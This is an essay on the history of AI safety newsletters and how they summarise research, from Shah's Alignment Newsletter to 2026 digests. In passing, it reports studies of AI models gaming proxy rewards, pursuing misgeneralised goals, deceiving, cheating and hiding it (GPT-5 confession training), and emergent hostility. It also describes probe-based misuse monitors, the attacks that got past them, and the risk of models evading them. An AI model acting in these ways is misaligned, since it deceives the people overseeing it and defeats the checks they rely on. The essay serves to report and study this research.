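No newsletter appeared for more than five months after issue 171. In issue 172, which the podcast feed dates to 5 July 2022, Shah apologised for the gap. He said he had been really busy, but was also "a bit tired of writing it" and lacked motivation. He meant to resume the newsletter but would not promise a weekly schedule.

The issue contained no research summaries, only job advertisements and other notices whose deadlines had not yet passed. One notice was for a survey, run with the Centre for Effective Altruism, that asked people which resources they found most useful for learning about alignment or keeping track of it. Issue 173, the last, followed about two weeks later.

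In issue 172, Shah gave reasons for the gap before that issue, when he still planned to continue the newsletter. The same reasons probably explain why it ended, since he had already complained in 2019 that other work mattered more and that reading papers had become less useful to him. He had made a rolling commitment in 2019, but by July 2022 he was no longer promising any particular schedule.

Some readers did not notice that the newsletter had ended. In a later forum thread, *What are the best non-LW places to read on alignment progress?*, one user recommended it but said they had not kept up with it. Another replied that it seemed to have stopped in July 2022.

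Shah stayed in the field. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the research of their safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. The summary was the team's first major update in nearly two years.

### Could someone else have taken over?

Forum users disagreed about this in early 2023, in a thread called *Review AI Alignment posts* about how the field should review its own research. One commenter wanted LessWrong to hire part-time staff to bring all relevant work onto the forum, so that researchers would not have to follow Arxiv Sanity and various company and personal blogs separately. The same staff could put together a newsletter. The commenter said that alignment newsletters tend not to survive, including Shah's attempted revival, and did not think doing the job well required someone as competent as him. Another user replied that it takes very rare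 skills, because summarising well is really hard and having interesting opinions about papers is even harder.

The contributor scheme is the best evidence on the question, and it partly supports the first commenter. Shah found several people who could write good summaries and were easy to train. But he chose them by their writing samples and continued to edit the newsletter himself. Most of them also left, even though they could be paid. A salaried post might have kept someone longer than occasional paid summaries did.

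Opinions are harder to delegate. In the same thread, Shah estimated that publishing the feedback he gave authors privately would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to make it understandable to people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He also doubted that a formal review process would fix weak research, because the reviewers would have to reason better than the people they reviewed. A commenter objected that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted that he had overstated the point but still did not expect reviewers to catch the problems.

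## The ML Safety Newsletter and other digests (2021 to 2026)

Dan Hendrycks had begun summarising papers on robustness for Shah in 2018. When the Alignment Newsletter stopped in July 2022, he already had his own newsletter and did not take over Shah's. He wanted to reach machine learning researchers outside AI safety rather than the people in the field Shah wrote for. In his first issue, *ICLR Safety Paper Roundup* (2021), he announced a monthly newsletter on empirical safety research that would be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community".

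The focus on "empirical" research excluded much of what Shah covered, such as forum posts about systems that nobody had built yet. Hendrycks mostly chose papers that reported experiments on existing models, and he looked for them where his intended readers published. Issue 1 drew on submissions to ICLR, and issue 3, *NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup*, drew on papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference in the field. In issue 1, he also shared a call for grant proposals from the US National Science Foundation and noted which of its topics overlapped with safety. This might have been the most persuasive item for researchers with no particular interest in safety.

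### Issue 1 and its four headings

The first issue gave three papers a paragraph each and listed twelve more as links, with a one-line description of each. It sorted them by the four problems that Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had presented as ready for research:

- **Robustness** means withstanding hazards. The featured paper added a second, coarser encoding of each picture to the input of an image-recognition network. Accuracy on a set of cartoons, paintings, origami and toys, which were unlike the training pictures, rose from 33.0% to 44.8%. Hendrycks noted that nobody was sure why it worked so well.
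- **Monitoring** means identifying hazards. The featured paper introduced TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions.
- **Alignment** means steering machine learning systems. The featured paper concerned proxy gaming, where a system exploits faults in the rough measure its designers used in place of their real objective. It found this in simulations of traffic control, a COVID response and blood glucose control, and in an Atari game.
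- **External safety** means reducing hazards in deployment. It had only two links, one of them to an analysis of security flaws in code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Hendrycks later renamed this heading "systemic safety".

Alignment, the subject of Shah's whole newsletter, is only one of four headings in the ML Safety Newsletter. This suited Hendrycks's purpose, because someone who already worked on robustness could find their own subject treated as safety research.

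The five-sentence entry on TruthfulQA reports that GPT-3 imitated human misconceptions and that larger models did so more often. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 17% worse than a model with 125 million. The entry also warns that simple training objectives can lead models to repeat misinformation, and that researchers will have to find ways to counteract this. It does not explain how the test scores an answer, or whether the 17% is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points, so a reader would need the paper to interpret the number.

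Hendrycks put the warning right after the results without a break, so a reader cannot tell whether it came from the paper or from him. Shah would have put it in a separate opinion.

### Criticism inside the summary

Issue 6 of the ML Safety Newsletter covers a paper by Shah et al. on goal misgeneralisation. They argue that an AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one. Such a system behaves well in training but competently pursues a different goal when conditions change. Shah et al. distinguish this from capability misgeneralisation, where the system stops working properly, and worry more about goal misgeneralisation because a competent system can do more harm than a broken one.

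The entry then argues that this distinction may not last:

1. Current agents get stuck or behave randomly, which is clearly a failure of capability. Future agents will have routines for recovering from such failures and continuing towards their objective.
2. Suppose one of these agents uses a neural network to understand its goal, and the network gets it wrong. The recovery routines keep the agent going, so an ordinary error in the network becomes determined pursuit of the wrong goal.
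3. If the two failures are that hard to separate, work on goal misgeneralisation may end up making systems more capable in general. Researchers might do better to work on specific problems, such as models of human values that hold up in unforeseen circumstances.

The entry also gives a human example. Albert Einstein called his involvement in the Manhattan Project the greatest mistake of his life. He may have had the wrong goal, building nuclear weapons, or he may have had the right goal, benefiting humanity, but failed to predict the suffering that would follow.

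About half the entry consists of this argument, and little more than the word "However" separates it from the summary. A commenter replied that a failure is one of alignment if the model "knew" its designers would not want what it was doing. The commenter admitted that this test mostly does not work on present systems, but added that the paper briefly discusses the test, a discussion the entry had not mentioned. Shah had avoided strong public criticism partly for fear of caricaturing other people's views, and this omission is a mild case of such caricature. But the criticism also drew a reply that improved the discussion, and his own mild opinions seldom drew such replies.

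Later issues made smaller criticisms in the same way. Center for AI Safety's *MLSN #7* covers a method for finding what a language model internally represents as true, which did 4% better on average than asking the model directly. The entry adds that the method might pick up the lies a model would tell instead of what it represents as true. Center for AI Safety's *MLSN #8* describes an experiment in which people rated AI-written statements of a group's common ground above human-written ones. It usefully points out, in one sentence, that the paper does not seem to discuss whether the AI-written statements did well because they were watered down.

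The newsletter was less independent when it covered work from its own publisher, the Center for AI Safety. *MLSN #9* has entries on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark for deception and power-seeking in AI agents, and on a conceptual paper arguing that natural selection favours AIs over humans. The Center listed both as its own research in *AISN #28* (2023), its review of that year, but the entries in *MLSN #9* do not mention the connection. Issue 19, from 2026, names the Center among the institutions behind one of the papers it covers. Shah had the same difficulty when he covered his own posts, though his readers knew he had written them.

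### Writers and pace

Hendrycks wrote the introductions to the first and third issues in the first person, and by the third he had dropped the word "monthly". By issue 7, the introduction named the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco nonprofit he directs, as the writer. By issue 9, "accessible" had replaced "palatable" in the introduction.

Issue 10 came out on 13 September 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's forum page. A monthly newsletter begun in 2021 would have passed issue 20 by then. The next four issues were further apart, spread over nearly two years. The *ML Safety Newsletter* entry on Reletter, a site that tracks newsletters, gives only rough ages for the issues, but these put issue 14 around the middle of 2025. A forum directory of newsletters came to list the newsletter as no longer active, next to Shah's.

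The newsletter then recovered, with issues 15 and 16 following in about August and September 2025. Alice Blair, whose LessWrong profile reads "I write the ML Safety Newsletter", lists issue 17 on 19 November 2025, issue 18 on 20 January 2026 and issue 19 on 12 March 2026. *Media channels*, a directory of AI safety information sources last updated on 11 March 2026, describes the newsletter as "bimonthly-ish" and co-written by Hendrycks. As of June 2026, Blair's page showed no issue 20, but the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Publications* still offered subscriptions.

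The newsletter has averaged roughly one issue every three months, well short of the original plan. But it resumed after a pause that looked permanent, while Shah's newsletter did not. One likely reason is that an organisation published it, so a new writer could take over. It was also easier to hand over because short summaries of experimental papers depend less on who writes them than Shah's opinions did.

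The revived newsletter has drawn about as little response from readers as Shah's did. On LessWrong, issues 17 to 19 received 5, 14 and 6 points and three comments in total, though most readers may well get it by email.

### An honesty experiment from issue 19

By 2026, each research entry had a one-sentence "TLDR", a description of the work, and a section headed "Why This Matters". The first entry in the ML Safety Newsletter issue *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 to admit when it had broken the company's safety policy.

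Researchers trained GPT-5 with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for doing well. In a quarter of cases, the model also wrote a report after the task on whether it had complied with the policy. A second language model judged the report, and the reward in these cases depended only on the report's accuracy, so a model that cheated and admitted it got as much reward as one that complied and said so.

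The researchers then tested GPT-5 in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as questions about obscure facts that can lead a model to invent an answer, and problems it could solve only by cheating. It confessed much more often than it did without the training.

According to the entry, the reward has to work this way because training that punished confessed behaviour would favour models that hide bad behaviour as much as models that behave well. The researchers therefore used separate examples for confession training and task training.

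This is a better explanation than the 2021 TruthfulQA entry, because a reader can follow the reasoning behind the design without opening the paper. The evaluation is harder to judge, because the entry doesn't give the confession rates or describe how the researchers distinguished confusion from deliberate concealment. "Why This Matters" includes the claim that every observed failure to confess came from confusion. That is the most reassuring result in the entry and the one that most needs support, since a model that hides something well could look confused.

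The separate heading resembles Shah's format, but Shah gave an outsider's judgement of a paper, while "Why This Matters" argues that the paper is important, which encourages overstatement. Another entry in issue 19 covers a study of how conversations with Anthropic's Claude can leave people with less control over their own decisions. The description carefully distinguishes actual rates of disempowerment, which are difficult to measure from chats alone, from the potential for disempowerment, which has been rising in user feedback data along with factors that amplify it. The TLDR nevertheless describes an increasing number of users "becoming disempowered", and "Why This Matters" refers to a "substantial fraction of users" without giving the fraction. Someone who read only those two parts would get a stronger claim than the description supports.

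### A second newsletter for general readers

*MLSN #9* also announced the AI Safety Newsletter, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched in 2023. It was meant to come out more often than the ML Safety Newsletter, cover more than technical papers and suit a broader audience. The two have since become very different. CAIS tells readers of the AI Safety Newsletter that they need no technical background, and recommends the ML Safety Newsletter "for highly technical safety news".

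In Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listings, the AI Safety Newsletter came out weekly in May and early June 2023, and about every two weeks in the second half of 2026. Its 2026 index starts at issue 68, and issue 86 appeared on 24 November, so CAIS published 19 issues in less than eleven months, as many as the ML Safety Newsletter had in its whole history up to March.

The subjects explain much of the difference in pace. Recent headlines on the Center for AI Safety's archive page cover Anthropic's move to become a public company, the US midterm elections, a White House accord with six AI companies and the start of a dialogue between the United States and China. Such news is out of date within days, while a paper can still be worth covering after two months. The newsletter also includes some research, such as a benchmark in issue 82 that tests models' tendency to cheat, alongside the politics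 and business. Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks have bylines on every issue from June to November 2026, and Blair is also credited on two of them.

General readers seem to have subscribed in much larger numbers. At the end of 2023, CAIS counted more than 7,500 subscribers to the two newsletters together. A year later, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) reported more than 24,000 for the AI Safety Newsletter alone, three times as many as at the start of 2024. That implies about 8,000 at the start of the year, more than "over 7,500" suggests for both newsletters, so the number of ML Safety Newsletter subscribers can't be calculated from these rounded figures. They do suggest that the AI Safety Newsletter had most of the subscribers within its first year. By the end of 2024, its list was about nine times as long as Shah's had been in 2022. Its more recent growth is uncertain because its front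 page gives an undated count of "over 23,000".

A researcher who subscribed only to the larger newsletter would follow AI policy closely but miss most of the papers. The original aim of reaching machine learning researchers therefore still depends on the smaller, less frequent newsletter.

### Two other research digests

Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety research hackathons, started its weekly ML Safety Updates in 2022, soon after Shah's last issue. For the first seven weeks, these were YouTube videos of four to six minutes. In October Apart added a podcast and an email because it thought existing newsletters either favoured particular topics or had not kept up over the previous year.

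The edition of 20 October shows how these differed from Hendrycks's newsletter, because its main item is an argument rather than an experiment. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, had questioned the usual case for existential risk from AI, which holds that superhuman systems will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad, and that the systems will overpower humanity. The update lists her objections to each step, including that a system might learn human values from data well enough, much as image generators learn that faces have noses. It also includes a reply by Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who expected a large gap between AI and human abilities. They argued that even if AI were slightly aligned, as Grace suggests, people would need its help to avoid building more capable and less aligned systems.

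One of Shah's readers had proposed in 2019 that two of a newsletter's writers study the same piece. Apart could instead show readers a disagreement by reporting a published reply. It also invited anyone who thought an update had misrepresented them to comment on the manuscript.

A shared document from Apart Research contains issues 27 and 28 and advertises a hackathon on 26 May, apparently in 2023. If Apart started counting with the October email, it had published almost every week until then. It is unclear when the updates ended.

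Johannes Gasteiger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, chose a slower, monthly pace. He selects the AI safety papers he finds most interesting, mainly machine learning research and work on the most advanced models. The February 2025 edition of his newsletter, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, names a paper of the month, followed by a list of highlights. The top paper was a study of emergent misalignment, which found that models fine-tuned on insecure code showed deceptive tendencies and general hostility to humans without being trained to. Like Shah's highlights, the top pick helps busy readers decide what to open first, but it also reflects one person's taste.

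A monthly schedule also lets related papers build up, so that Gasteiger can treat them together. The January edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) compares two systems for catching misuse, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Both begin with a probe, a small and cheap classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and pass suspicious cases to a full language model. The entry sets out how they differ:

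| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Where the probe reads | All layers of the model | One middle layer |
| What it checks | The user's input and the model's output | The input only |
| Type of misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyberattacks |
| Result | Strong results when testers tried to break it | Known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time under every method |

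With two separate summaries, readers would have had to work this out themselves. The entry also notes that DeepMind took on the harder domain, so the results row doesn't mislead readers. Gasteiger works for the other company, so the remark is to his credit. He adds that both systems target misuse by people, and that neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade the probe.

### Machine-written summaries

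All these editors faced more papers than they could read. The Guardrail, a weekly digest of AI safety papers from arXiv, reported reviewing 698 papers for one issue and selecting ten. Shah's usual 15 hours would have given him a little over a minute for each of that many papers. Software may have done at least some of the sorting, although a person could also get through the list by reading only titles.

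Subscribers can check a summary by opening the paper, but they can't easily tell whether the best paper of the week was among the 688 left out. The summaries can also be too favourable. One entry in The Guardrail calls its paper's method "novel and stealthy" and the weakness it exposes "critical", which is how authors describe their own work. Without an opinion like Shah's to correct for this, a summary that stays faithful to an abstract will repeat the authors' enthusiasm.

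A good test of machine-written summaries would therefore check both whether the facts match the paper and whether each claim is as narrow as the paper's evidence, since a summary can easily turn a finding about a few models in one experiment into a finding about AI in general. It should check human digests the same way, since people make mistakes too, as in the entry on Claude users and Shah's entry on scaling laws. It would also need to test the models that digests use now, because an older model's error rate is a poor guide to how often newer ones make mistakes.

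Even a low error rate could matter more when language models write the digests than when people do. Gasteiger and Blair are unlikely to misread a paper in the same way, but several digests using the same model could all repeat one mistake and start an information cascade.
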